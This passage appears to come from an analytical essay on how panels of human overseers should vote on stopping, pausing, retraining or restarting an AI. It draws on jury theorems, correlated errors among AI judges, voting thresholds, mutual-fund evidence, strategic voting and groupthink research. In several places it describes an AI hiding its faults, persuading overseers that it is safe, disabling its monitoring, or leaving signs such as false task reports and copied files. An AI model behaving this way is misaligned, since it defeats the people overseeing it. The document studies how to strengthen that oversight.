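| Code review | 357 programs, 157 with a planted bug | 0.527 | 0.458 |
| Truthfulness | 400 answers, either true or a plausible misconception | 0.522 | 0.467 |

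Increasing the number of models from three to 25 reduced the loss by a tenth to a fifth on three tasks, but increased it slightly in mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than guessing.

The correlations between downloadable models from different families were high, with *ρ* averaging 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that did not. Most pairs fell between 0.24 and 0.85. Across that range, a majority vote of unlimited size among judges with a competence of 0.8 would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time. Repeated answers from the same model had a median *ρ* of 1.00, and taking the majority of three such answers reduced the loss by only 0.001.

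*SynthAVE* found an advantage in mixing model families, but Li and Hai found no clear advantage once they had allowed for differences in ability. An organisation should therefore measure whether two judges err on the same cases, because judges from different makers may still do so.

The main test did not let the models reason before answering. In a repeat that allowed reasoning, the estimated correlations on bad items fell for the downloadable models on all four tasks, though the fall in mathematics could have been due to chance. The eight commercial models showed no clear change on the two tasks that allowed a comparison. Their *ρ* went from 0.90 to 0.84 in fact checking and from 0.78 to 0.76 in truthfulness, but both changes were within the margin of error.

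Li and Hai then tested whether measured correlations could predict a panel's mistakes. They estimated each model's error rates and correlations from the odd-numbered items, then used them to predict the loss at every possible voting threshold on the even-numbered items. These predictions accounted for 96.7% of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independent errors.

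They also used the predictions to choose how many votes approval should require, given the relative seriousness of the two errors. Requiring a simple majority gave an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by the seriousness of the errors, while assuming that members erred independently, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for correlations as well reduced it to 50.77, a total improvement of 15.7%. About 82% of that improvement came from choosing the threshold by the seriousness of the errors. Accounting for correlations changed the threshold in about 41% of cases, but the change usually had little effect on the loss.

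This is encouraging for a company that doesn't know how correlated its overseers' errors are, since it could get most of the benefit of a better voting rule by considering how bad each kind of error is. But the experiment treated one kind of error as at most four times as bad as the other, and missing an AI catastrophe could be far worse than that, relative to a false alarm. The even-numbered items also came from the same four tests as the odd-numbered ones, whereas overseers facing a new kind of AI would have no similar cases from which to estimate how correlated their errors are.

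### How much should agreement reassure anyone?

Good panels are often divided, although people often treat division as a sign of trouble and unanimity as strong evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) counts a panel as divided if at least two members are on each side. It shows that with 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the panel is divided in about 61%. If advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is divided more often than its majority is right.

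A narrow majority is less likely to be right than a wide one. When 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right in 93.8% of all cases, but in only 84.5% of cases where the vote is eight to six.

Unanimity is less reassuring if errors are correlated. Five independent members with a competence of 0.8 all agree in 33% of cases, and only about one in 1,000 of those unanimous verdicts is wrong. With *ρ* = 0.5, they all agree in 54% of cases, and about one in 22 of the unanimous verdicts is wrong. Anyone who assumed the errors were independent would be far too confident. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which both individuals and small groups often made this mistake with correlated evidence.

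Too little disagreement can therefore be a warning sign. A panel has what Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit" when it splits less often than a panel of independent members would, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability. A company could check for this deficit in the practice cases it uses to select overseers.

Li and Hai show that complete agreement can be weaker evidence than near-agreement. In their example, each of nine members approves 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and the members' errors are more correlated on the bad ones. Nine approvals are then weaker evidence than eight that a proposal is good, because a unanimous vote is more likely to mean that something has misled everyone. The same could happen with an AI that hides its faults, since it may fool all its overseers at once, while a safe system gives them no common reason to misjudge it.

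### One report, one adviser or the AI's own account

A large panel that relies on one monitoring report can be at best as accurate as that report. Separate reports from several teams would help less if the teams shared a tool that the AI could evade.

An AI adviser creates a similar problem, even if each overseer consults it privately. Li and Hai's results suggest that repeated answers from one model are nearly copies of each other. The advisers' errors would still be correlated if each overseer consulted a model from a different family. If the overseers simply followed that advice, with a competence of 0.8 and a *ρ* of 0.6, close to the average Li and Hai measured, the majority of an unlimited panel would be wrong 14% of the time. Overseers who sometimes reject the advice can do better. But as with an opinion leader, if their own competence is 0.8, they must follow a shared adviser less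 than 37.5% of the time for a large panel to outvote its mistakes reliably.

The AI's own account of its behaviour is the riskiest evidence for members to share, because it comes from the system under suspicion. It may also be unusually persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament, even when the experts chose the issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to charity.

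An AI that argued that it was safe when it was not could mislead every overseer who talked to it, and secret voting afterwards would not make their errors independent. However, these experiments did not involve decisions about shutting down an AI, and persuasion causes an error only if it leads people to the wrong conclusion. The experiments also measured how well AI persuades individuals, so they do not show whether a group would be harder to persuade.

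Hackenburg and colleagues traced the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could produce quickly. After coaching, human experts matched an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. A company could therefore limit how much an AI may submit in its own defence. It could also keep some panel members from reading the AI's account, so that their votes rest on other evidence.

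## How many votes should it take to stop an AI?

Most of the panels described so far acted on a majority vote. A lower threshold, such as two votes out of five, stops more dangerous systems but also more safe ones, and a higher threshold stops fewer of both. The threshold can matter more than the size of the panel. In the example worked out below, five overseers who need two votes to stop an AI do less damage on average than nine who need a majority.

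### Chains of approval and single approvers

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. They compared two extremes: a hierarchy, in which a proposal must pass a chain of people who all have to approve it, and a polyarchy, in which a proposal goes ahead as soon as any one person approves it. They built the model to compare central planning with free markets, where an inventor rejected by one investor can try another.

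A hierarchy, in which every manager must approve a proposal, blocks more proposals, both good and bad, than a polyarchy, in which any one manager can approve it. If two managers each independently approve half of the proposals they see, a hierarchy lets through 25 in 100 and a polyarchy lets through 75. Adding reviewers to a hierarchy blocks even more. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each reviewer independently approved 95% of good proposals, only about 13% would survive 40 reviews.

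An AI company that sends every important decision through the same long chain of approvals will be cautious about releasing models but reckless about shutting them down. The chain will keep most dangerous models from the public, but it will also hold back safe ones. When someone proposes shutting down a dangerous model, it will usually keep running because the proposal has to pass through the same chain.

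*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to k-of-n rules and to the cost of examining each case. In a panel of five, all five members review every AI. In a chain of five, members review the AI in turn, and the first refusal to approve a shutdown ends the process. If each member is like the steady overseer, who votes to stop 80% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones, the chain needs an average of 1.1 reviews for a safe AI and 3.4 for a dangerous one. The chain takes less effort than the panel, but it may take longer because its members don't review the AI at the same time.

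### Evidence from mutual funds

This theory is hard to test on real organisations because they seldom record the good opportunities they turned down. Mutual funds are an exception, since outsiders can see which shares a fund bought, which it could have bought, and how all of them performed. Csaszar studied 153,457 purchases by 609 American funds between late 2004 and early 2007, and used analysts' descriptions to sort the funds by how they made decisions.

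Csaszar measured errors of commission, which are buying shares that then do badly, and errors of omission, which are passing over shares that do well. The study compared each fund with 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the shares the fund might have bought, and expressed the fund's errors as standardised scores. Random picking would score zero, and a higher score means more error.

| Who can approve a purchase | Funds | Shares bought per quarter | Omission score | Commission score |
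|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of several managers | 52 | 26.1 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| A single manager | 324 | 15.3 | −0.17 | 0.15 |
| All managers together | 233 | 15.9 | −0.12 | 0.10 |

The results match the theory. Funds in which any manager could buy alone made fewer errors of omission and more errors of commission than funds that needed agreement, and both differences remained after Csaszar controlled for fund size, risk and investment style. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but Csaszar found no statistically significant difference between them and the funds that needed agreement.

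Decision structure shifted errors from one kind to the other without reducing the total. The two scores add up to roughly zero in every row, so the funds were about as accurate overall as random picking. Economists would expect this in the stock market, where prices already reflect most of what anyone knows. The shift hardly matters to a fund, because missing a one-dollar gain costs as much as losing a dollar. It would matter a great deal to people overseeing an AI if a miss were far worse than a false alarm.

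The evidence has weaknesses. When an analyst named several managers together without saying how they divided the work, Csaszar assumed that they had to agree on purchases. Hardly any funds changed their structure during the period, so the study compares different funds and cannot show what happens when one fund changes its rule. The effects were also small compared with the randomness of share prices. However, structure made no difference to errors in selling, which further supports the theory. Fund managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over purchases but that sales are often semi-automatic, so a voting rule would have little effect on sales.

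### Five overseers and five thresholds

Less than 1% of the funds used a threshold between one manager and all of them, so the study cannot show how well intermediate rules work. The table below gives calculated results for every possible threshold with five independent overseers like the steady one, assuming that 1% of AI systems are dangerous and that a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit.

| Votes needed to stop the AI | Stops a dangerous AI | Stops a safe AI | Expected loss if a miss costs 1,000 | Expected loss if a miss costs 100 |
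|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 80% | 10% | 2.10 | 0.30 |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 41% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two of five | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.15 | 0.087 |
| Three of five (majority) | 94.2% | 0.9% | 0.59 | 0.066 |
| Four of five | 73.7% | 0.05% | 2.63 | 0.26 |
| All five | 33% | 0.001% | 6.72 | 0.67 |

If a miss counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the best rule is to stop the AI when at least two of five members vote to stop it. This rule stops over seven more safe systems in every hundred than a majority rule does, but it cuts the share of dangerous systems left running from 5.8% to 0.7%. If a miss counts as a loss of only 100 units, the majority rule is slightly better.

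Under a bad rule, a group can do much worse than one person. If five people must all agree to stop an AI, they leave two thirds of dangerous systems running, and their expected loss is more than three times that of a single overseer. Adding members would not help, because each new member might also miss the danger. If any one of three overseers can stop the AI, the expected loss is 0.35 when leaving a dangerous system running counts as a loss of 1,000 units, compared with 0.59 for a five-member committee that decides by majority. A nine-member majority lowers the loss to 0.20, which is still higher than the 0.15 for a five-member committee in which any two members can stop the AI.

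When a miss counts as a loss of 1,000 units, stopping every AI without review would have an expected loss of 0.99, less than half that of the single overseer. If the stakes were this lopsided, one person with these error rates should not have the authority to keep an AI running. A panel with a suitable threshold is worth having because it lets most safe systems run and still catches nearly all the dangerous ones.

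### Why two votes out of five can be enough

It may seem odd to stop an AI when three of five competent people think it is safe. They are in fact probably right. Each vote to stop multiplies the odds of danger by 8, because an overseer is eight times as likely to cast it against a dangerous AI as against a safe one (80% compared with 10%). Each vote to leave the AI alone divides the odds by 4.5 (90% compared with 20%). Starting from a 1% chance of danger, the votes imply the following:

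| Votes to stop, out of five | Chance that the AI is dangerous | Stopping is better if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005% | about 183,000 false alarms |
| 1 | 0.02% | about 5,100 false alarms |
| 2 | 0.7% | 141 false alarms |
| 3 | 20% | 3.9 false alarms |
| 4 | 90% | 0.11 false alarms |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.003 false alarms |

If two members vote to stop the AI and three vote against, it is slightly less likely to be dangerous than it seemed before the vote. But a 0.7% chance of losing 1,000 units is an average loss of 7, while a needless stop loses only 1. Stopping an AI that is probably safe can therefore be justified if the average loss from letting it run is greater than the average loss from stopping it.

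The right-hand column also shows that a company needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With a 1% chance of danger, two of five is the best rule whether a miss is 150 or 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so a company whose estimate was wrong by a factor of ten might still choose the right threshold. If 5% of systems are dangerous and a miss counts as 50 units of loss, as in the first example of expected loss, two of five again does better than a majority (0.094 compared with 0.153).

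Sah and Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind. Translated to shutdowns, the best threshold is no higher than a simple majority if two conditions hold:

- stopping an AI picked at random, without examining it, would do more good than harm on average;
- a member is less likely to vote to stop a safe AI than to overlook a dangerous one.

If an organisation expects nearly all its systems to be harmless and regards a shutdown as about as bad as the harm it prevents, the best threshold is at least half the votes, and the organisation has good reason to require broad agreement. Much of the disagreement about how easy it should be to stop an AI may therefore be about how likely systems are to be harmful and how bad a shutdown is compared with that harm, rather than about how groups work.

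### Larger panels and shared mistakes

Sah and Stiglitz also showed that the best threshold rises as a panel grows, but by less than the number of new members. With a miss at 1,000 units, the best threshold is one vote in a panel of three, two in a panel of five, three in a panel of seven and four in a panel of nine. In very large panels it settles at about 42% of the votes, whatever the stakes, because the evidence from so many independent votes outweighs any difference in how bad the two kinds of error are.

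A company that enlarges a panel without revising the voting rule will change the panel's error rates by accident. If two votes are enough to stop a system, a panel of five overseers stops 8% of safe systems and a panel of nine stops 23%. If the vote must be unanimous, the larger panel stops fewer systems, both safe and unsafe.

Correlated errors can lower the best threshold. Suppose the scores behind the overseers' votes have a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, as in the earlier examples, and a miss causes a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is 1.52 for a majority, 0.83 for two of five and 0.53 for any one of five, so a single vote should now be enough to stop the AI. Four overseers' votes that there is no danger are weaker evidence that the fifth is wrong if all four may have made the same mistake.

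This advice has a limit, because when any one member can stop the AI, the false alarm rate depends heavily on the most nervous member. The calculation assumes that each member raises a false alarm 10% of the time. If one of five independent members did so half the time, a rule requiring one vote would stop 67% of safe systems, while a rule requiring two would stop only 20%. Requiring a second vote protects the panel from one unreliable member and, unlike a majority rule, still lets a minority stop the AI.

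### Different thresholds for pausing, retraining and restarting

A false alarm does more harm when the correction is harder to undo. If a miss does 1,000 units of harm and a needless pause does 1, two votes of five should be enough to pause. If needless retraining does 50 units of harm, a miss is only 20 times as bad, and a majority is the best threshold in the table above. If a needless deletion does 500 units, a miss is only twice as bad, and the best threshold is four votes of five.

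These figures treat each correction as the only alternative to leaving the AI running. But a panel can pause the AI first and decide later whether to retrain or delete it. If the pause works, it removes most of the immediate danger, so the panel can wait for better evidence at much less risk. It therefore makes sense to require fewer votes for a pause than for retraining or deletion. A low threshold for pausing does not suit an AI that people's lives depend on, because a needless pause would kill people.

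The rule for restarting an AI has to match the rule for stopping it. If two members of a five-member panel can pause the AI but three can restart it, the three who voted against the pause can reverse it at once, and the panel is back to majority rule. Under a two-vote stopping rule, the AI needs four of the five votes to keep running, so it should also need four to restart unless new evidence has appeared.

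Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act is a small example of a threshold set by the harm that an action could do. It covers remote biometric identification, in which an AI identifies people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

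This two-of-two rule allows action on an AI's report only if both checkers confirm it. If each checker independently confirmed 80% of true matches and 10% of false ones, both would confirm 64% of the true matches and 1% of the false ones. That trade-off is reasonable when a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person. If shutting down an AI also required two votes, and overseers had the same error rates, 36% of dangerous systems would be left running, compared with 20% under a single overseer. If either overseer could stop the AI, only 4% of dangerous systems would be left running, but 19% of safe systems would be stopped by mistake. These figures assume that the two people's errors are independent, which is doubtful if both checkers look at the same blurred photograph.

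The check does not apply yet. It was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for this class of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the same date for the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

### Voting against one's own judgment

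So far the overseers have voted for what they believed. A thoughtful overseer might not, even if their only aim is to help the group decide well. Suppose all five must agree to stop an AI, and one overseer thinks it is safe. That overseer's vote changes the outcome only if the other four all vote to stop. If those four are voting honestly, the AI is 90% likely to be dangerous in that case, even after counting the fifth overseer's belief that it is safe. The fifth overseer therefore does better to vote to stop, despite that belief.

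If everyone reasoned this way, everyone would always vote to stop, and the votes would reveal nothing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied such reasoning in criminal juries that must be unanimous to convict. They looked at voting in equilibrium, where no juror could improve the result by changing only their own behaviour. Jurors who privately think the defendant is innocent then still sometimes vote to convict. As a result, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person.

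The steady overseers show the same effect. With a 1% chance of danger, a miss that costs 100 units and a rule that all must agree to stop, the equilibrium is:

| Members | Vote to stop despite judging the AI safe | Dangerous systems left running | Safe systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% of the time | 34% | 7% |
| 5 | 59% of the time | 35% | 10% |
| 9 | 77% of the time | 35% | 12% |

Strategic voting partly makes up for the flaws of a unanimity rule. If all five voters must agree to stop a system, honest voters would leave 67% of dangerous systems running, and strategic voters would leave 35%. But strategic voters would also stop one safe system in ten, compared with one in 100,000 for honest voters. The strategic voters' expected loss is 0.45, which is worse than that of one person deciding alone (0.30) and nearly seven times that of five honest voters under majority rule.

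The reasoning is reversed if any one of the five members can stop the AI. An overseer who sees danger knows that their vote matters only when the other four have seen none. If those four are right as often as usual, the chance of danger is then 0.02%, so the overseer may decide to say nothing, even though the rule was meant to empower a lone objector. The problem disappears if the threshold suits the stakes. For example, if two of five votes are enough to stop the AI and a missed danger means a loss of 1,000 units, an overseer who assumes that the others vote honestly can do no better than to vote honestly too.

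Sah and Stiglitz had concluded, under fairly mild conditions, that committee members who think strategically will still vote honestly whatever the threshold. The two results conflict because they allow members different choices. Sah and Stiglitz compared a member who follows their own judgment with one who always votes against it. They did not consider members who vote the same way regardless of the evidence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors sometimes do.

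People could easily fail to follow such an intricate argument, so Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested it in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six people had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each person privately saw one ball from the jar, and its colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time. One answer stood for a conviction, and in some rounds the group could reach it only by a unanimous vote.

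Under unanimity, the theory predicts that people whose ball suggests innocence will vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. Without discussion beforehand, participants did so just over a third of the time in groups of three and just under half the time in groups of six. Many people therefore do vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but in the larger groups they did so less often than the theory predicts.

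That shortfall reduces wrongful convictions. If members of a group of six vote to convict against their own evidence just under half the time, the group convicts an innocent defendant about 7% of the time, compared with 19% at the predicted rate. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected. The experiment therefore gives more support to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's account of how individuals vote than to their conclusion about unanimity.

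*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) objects that the theory leaves out two features of real trials. A jury that cannot agree produces a mistrial, not an acquittal, and jurors can talk to each other. The paper identifies conditions under which, with either feature added, honest voting is an equilibrium and a unanimity rule produces fewer errors than any other rule. The mistrial argument applies poorly to AI. A court can retry the case and not count the mistrial as an error, but while a panel is deadlocked, the AI is either running or switched off, and either may be a mistake. The communication argument applies better, because overseers who can ask what the others have seen do not need to guess it from how they would vote.

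## Does discussion correct a group's mistakes or entrench them?

Overseers who discuss a case before they vote can share what they have seen and point out flaws in each other's reasoning. But discussion also ends their independence, because one persuasive overseer who is wrong may win over others who would have voted correctly.

### What talking adds to a vote

Discussion can make people more accurate. In experiments described in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest building, and some then discussed the questions online. Those who did then made a second estimate on their own, which was closer to the truth.

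The psychologist Robert Thorndike (1938) had people answer questions alone and then again in groups, and counted the mistakes that discussion corrected and the ones it introduced. According to *Group deliberation*, a chapter on decisions in companies, groups chose the right answer 79% of the time when most members had begun with it and 44% of the time when most had begun with a wrong answer. Overall, groups were right 66% of the time after discussion, while a majority vote beforehand would have been right 62% of the time.

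In every 100 questions, the majority was initially right on about 62 and wrong on 38. Discussion corrected about 17 of the 38 wrong answers and made about 13 of the 62 right ones wrong, for a net gain of four right answers. Collins (2018), in *Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie's Wiser*, describes the 62% as the average individual's score, but the other percentages add up only if it is the majority's.

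At those rates, discussion improves on a vote only if the initial majority is right less than about 68% of the time. A majority of five independent overseers like the steady one would initially judge about 94% of dangerous systems correctly, and discussion would cut that to 77%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because a panel that accurate usually starts with a lopsided majority, which is harder to talk out of a correct view. Still, as the initial vote becomes more accurate, discussion has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to overturn.

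Whether discussion corrects a group's mistakes depends largely on whether anyone can prove the right answer. *Group deliberation* distinguishes problems with a demonstrable solution from judgments that nobody can check at the time. If one overseer finds the line of code that lets an AI switch off its own monitoring, the others can look at it and change their minds. But nobody can yet prove a forecast that the AI will misbehave next month, so the more confident speaker may prevail whether or not they are right.

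### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion can help most when members know different things. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) tested whether groups make use of these differences. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four faults, while B and C each had four strengths and four faults. The other facts about each candidate were neutral.

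In some groups, every student read all the facts. In others, each of the four students read about all four of A's faults but only two of A's strengths, a different two for each student. Many of these students also read about all of B's strengths but only one of B's faults. This arrangement is now called a hidden profile. The group together has the facts that show which choice is best, but each member's share favors another option.

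Of the 18 groups whose members all had full information, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with scattered information, only 18% did, even though the experimenters had told everyone that other members might know things they did not. In the groups set up to favour B, discussion increased the bias, raising individual members' support for B from 61% to 75% and lowering their support for A from 25% to 20%. Of all 56 groups, 52 chose a candidate who had the most support, or tied for it, before discussion.

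Stasser and Titus give two reasons why the decisive facts in a hidden profile stay out of the conversation. A fact that everyone knows is more likely to come up, because any member can mention it. People also tend to mention facts that support the choice they already prefer.

Many later experiments produced the same result. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than with full information. Larger groups talked longer but spent a greater share of that time on facts everyone already knew. This extra talk is of little use, because in Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, only the amount of unshared information groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

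### Five overseers with one warning sign each

Suppose five overseers all know that an AI has passed its safety tests, and that this evidence puts the chance that it is dangerous at 1%. Each has also noticed one warning sign that the others have not: a gap in the logs, an unexplained network connection, a false report about a finished task, a copied file, or a test score that dropped for no clear reason. Each sign is twice as likely to appear if the AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and the signs are independent. If failing to stop a dangerous AI is 20 times as bad as stopping a safe one, stopping the AI is the better choice once the chance of danger exceeds about 4.8%.

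| Warning signs a member knows about | Chance that the AI is dangerous | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | Leave it running |
| 2 | 3.9% | Leave it running |
| 3 | 7.5% | Stop it |
| 4 | 14% | Stop it |
| 5 | 24% | Stop it |

If the overseers vote without talking, all five vote to leave the AI running, because none of them has enough evidence alone to stop it. Lowering the voting threshold does not help, even if a single vote is enough to stop the AI.

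Now suppose they meet, and each member has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. Someone will mention the safety tests 83% of the time, because all five members know about them, but each warning sign comes up only 30% of the time, because only one member knows about it. A majority will vote to stop the AI if at least two signs come up, since at least three members will then know of three or more signs. This happens in 47% of meetings. An ordinary discussion is much better than a silent vote, but it still leaves the AI running more than half the time. If the chair asks each member in turn to report anything unusual, all five signs come up and the committee stops the AI.

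One person who received all five reports would also stop it. The group's advantage in this example comes entirely from pooling the facts, which a company could also do by requiring staff to record every anomaly in one file and having someone read it.

The example assumes that people give new facts their proper weight, but *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that people discount information that contradicts their initial preference. A committee may therefore hear all five warnings and still leave the AI running.

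### Does disagreement help?

A committee whose members already disagree has more reason to look at the facts. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, each member's share of the facts made the best candidate look worse than the rest. The researchers then grouped people by the candidate they preferred before the discussion.

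| Before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| All members had full information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One group that agreed from the start mentioned no facts. Its members stated their preferences, found that they matched and chose the wrong candidate.

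These results are more encouraging than those of Stasser and Titus, who found no benefit from giving members conflicting information. But that information often failed to make members disagree, whereas Schulz-Hardt and colleagues formed groups from people who had already stated different preferences. They could not assign people entirely at random, especially the few who liked the best candidate from the start, so those few may have differed from the others in a way that also helped their groups.

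A company cannot count on sincere disagreement, so it might appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the committee favours. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups in free discussion, though with more personal conflict. It warns that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. Collins reports that Sunstein and Hastie identified another weakness, which is that people discount an objection if they know someone was told to make it. An overseer who believes that an AI is dangerous is therefore more useful than one assigned to argue that it is.

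A facilitator could also draw out what each member knows. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile about which city should host a sporting event. Some groups had a human facilitator and some had a language model, and neither had any information about the cities. The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, but neither kind of facilitator significantly improved the final decision.

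Córdova and colleagues had more success with 138 groups of three. Their AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives when a group seemed to be agreeing too early. All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of the groups with a facilitator and 32.6% of those without.

The difference may be partly due to the information members started with. Alsobay and colleagues gave every member information that favoured the same wrong city, while Córdova and colleagues gave each member information that favoured a different candidate, so their groups were more likely to start out divided. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the facilitator made unanimous votes more common. Some groups without a facilitator may have had a correct majority but not been counted as correct. An AI facilitator has an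 obvious drawback for people deciding whether to stop an AI if it is the system under suspicion or is closely related to it.

### Agreement makes people more confident

People who reach a judgment together tend to trust it more, so they give less weight to opinions from outside the group. In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities about the United States, alone or in pairs after discussion. They then showed participants other people's estimates and let them revise their own.

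Pairs were more confident than individuals and gave less weight to outside estimates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* reports that pairs were slightly more accurate at first but lost that advantage after the revisions. If they had given outside estimates as much weight as individuals did, their final estimates would have been significantly more accurate.

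Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2013), in *Groups weight outside information less than individuals do because they should*, objected to this interpretation because a pair's estimate already combines two opinions and so may deserve more weight than one outsider's. This would be decisive if the two opinions were independent, but discussion had made them less so. The pairs' first estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked alone gave an error of 34.4 points. The pairs would therefore have done best to give an individual outsider's estimate about as much weight as their own.

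Once a committee's members have persuaded each other that an AI is safe, the committee may be harder to correct than any of them would have been alone. This matters most when the warning comes from outside, such as from a customer or an independent tester.

### Janis's theory of groupthink

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis proposed the best-known theory of how discussion goes wrong, which he revised in *Groupthink* (1982). Janis compared American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with successes such as the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe. He argued that in the failures, members of a close-knit group wanted so much to agree that they stopped examining the alternatives. In his theory, certain conditions produce groupthink, which has recognisable symptoms and leads to predictable defects in the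 decision.

| Part of the theory | What Janis expected |
|---|---|
| Causes | A cohesive group, isolation from outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no methodical procedure for weighing evidence, members with similar backgrounds, and stress with little hope of finding a better option than the leader's |
| Symptoms | A feeling of invulnerability, explaining away warnings, unquestioned belief in the group's morality, contempt for opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and "mindguards" who shield the group from unwelcome information |
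| Defects | Considering too few options and goals, ignoring the risks of the favourite, never returning to rejected options, searching poorly for information, favouring evidence that fits, and making no backup plan |

Janis's theory easily applies to a company that runs an AI. Its executives may know each other well, share a belief in their product and work for a chief executive who wants to keep it running. But the theory fits so many situations that it needs careful testing, and Janis's method was open to hindsight bias. As Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* points out, once people know how a decision turned out, they find it hard to judge it by what was known at the time. Someone who knows that an invasion failed will easily find signs of bad discussion in the meetings that led to it.

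### Which parts of the theory hold up?

*Assessing Political Group Dynamics* (Tetlock et al., 1992) tested Janis's theory of groupthink on historical decisions. Raters read historians' accounts of the decisions, including those Janis had studied, and described each group on a standard set of scales. Groups with poor procedures and structures, such as isolation or a domineering leader, showed more of the predicted pressure to agree, but cohesion and stressful circumstances did not predict it.

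In a 1977 laboratory experiment by Matie Flowers, teams whose leader announced a preference early and discouraged other views proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Teams of acquaintances did no worse than teams of strangers. Esser (1998) reviewed such work in *Alive and Well After 25 Years* and found little support for the idea that cohesion causes groupthink, although Janis had made cohesion central to his theory.

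Familiarity among members can even help a group find the right answer. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when the crucial clues were divided among the members. The strangers mostly added up their individual opinions, while people who knew each other pooled what they knew. A company would therefore gain little by filling a committee with strangers simply to avoid groupthink.

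Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, concluded that researchers had rarely found groupthink's full pattern of causes, symptoms and defects. *Group deliberation* quotes harsher criticism from Fuller and Aldag (1998), who called the phenomenon "at best, irrelevant" and thought the theory had held back better research on groups.

In *So Right It's Wrong*, Baron (2005) argued from the same evidence that the symptoms of groupthink are real but appear in far more groups than Janis supposed, including ordinary ones that are neither cohesive nor under stress. If so, Janis was right about much of what happens in bad discussions but wrong about when to expect it, and even a calm committee of people who barely know each other would need protection.

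There is strong evidence that people sometimes go along with a group's mistakes. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors on about a third of the trials, though people who answered alone almost never made a mistake. When one actor gave the right answer, they conformed only about a quarter as often. One open objector on a committee can therefore make it much easier for others to say what they think.

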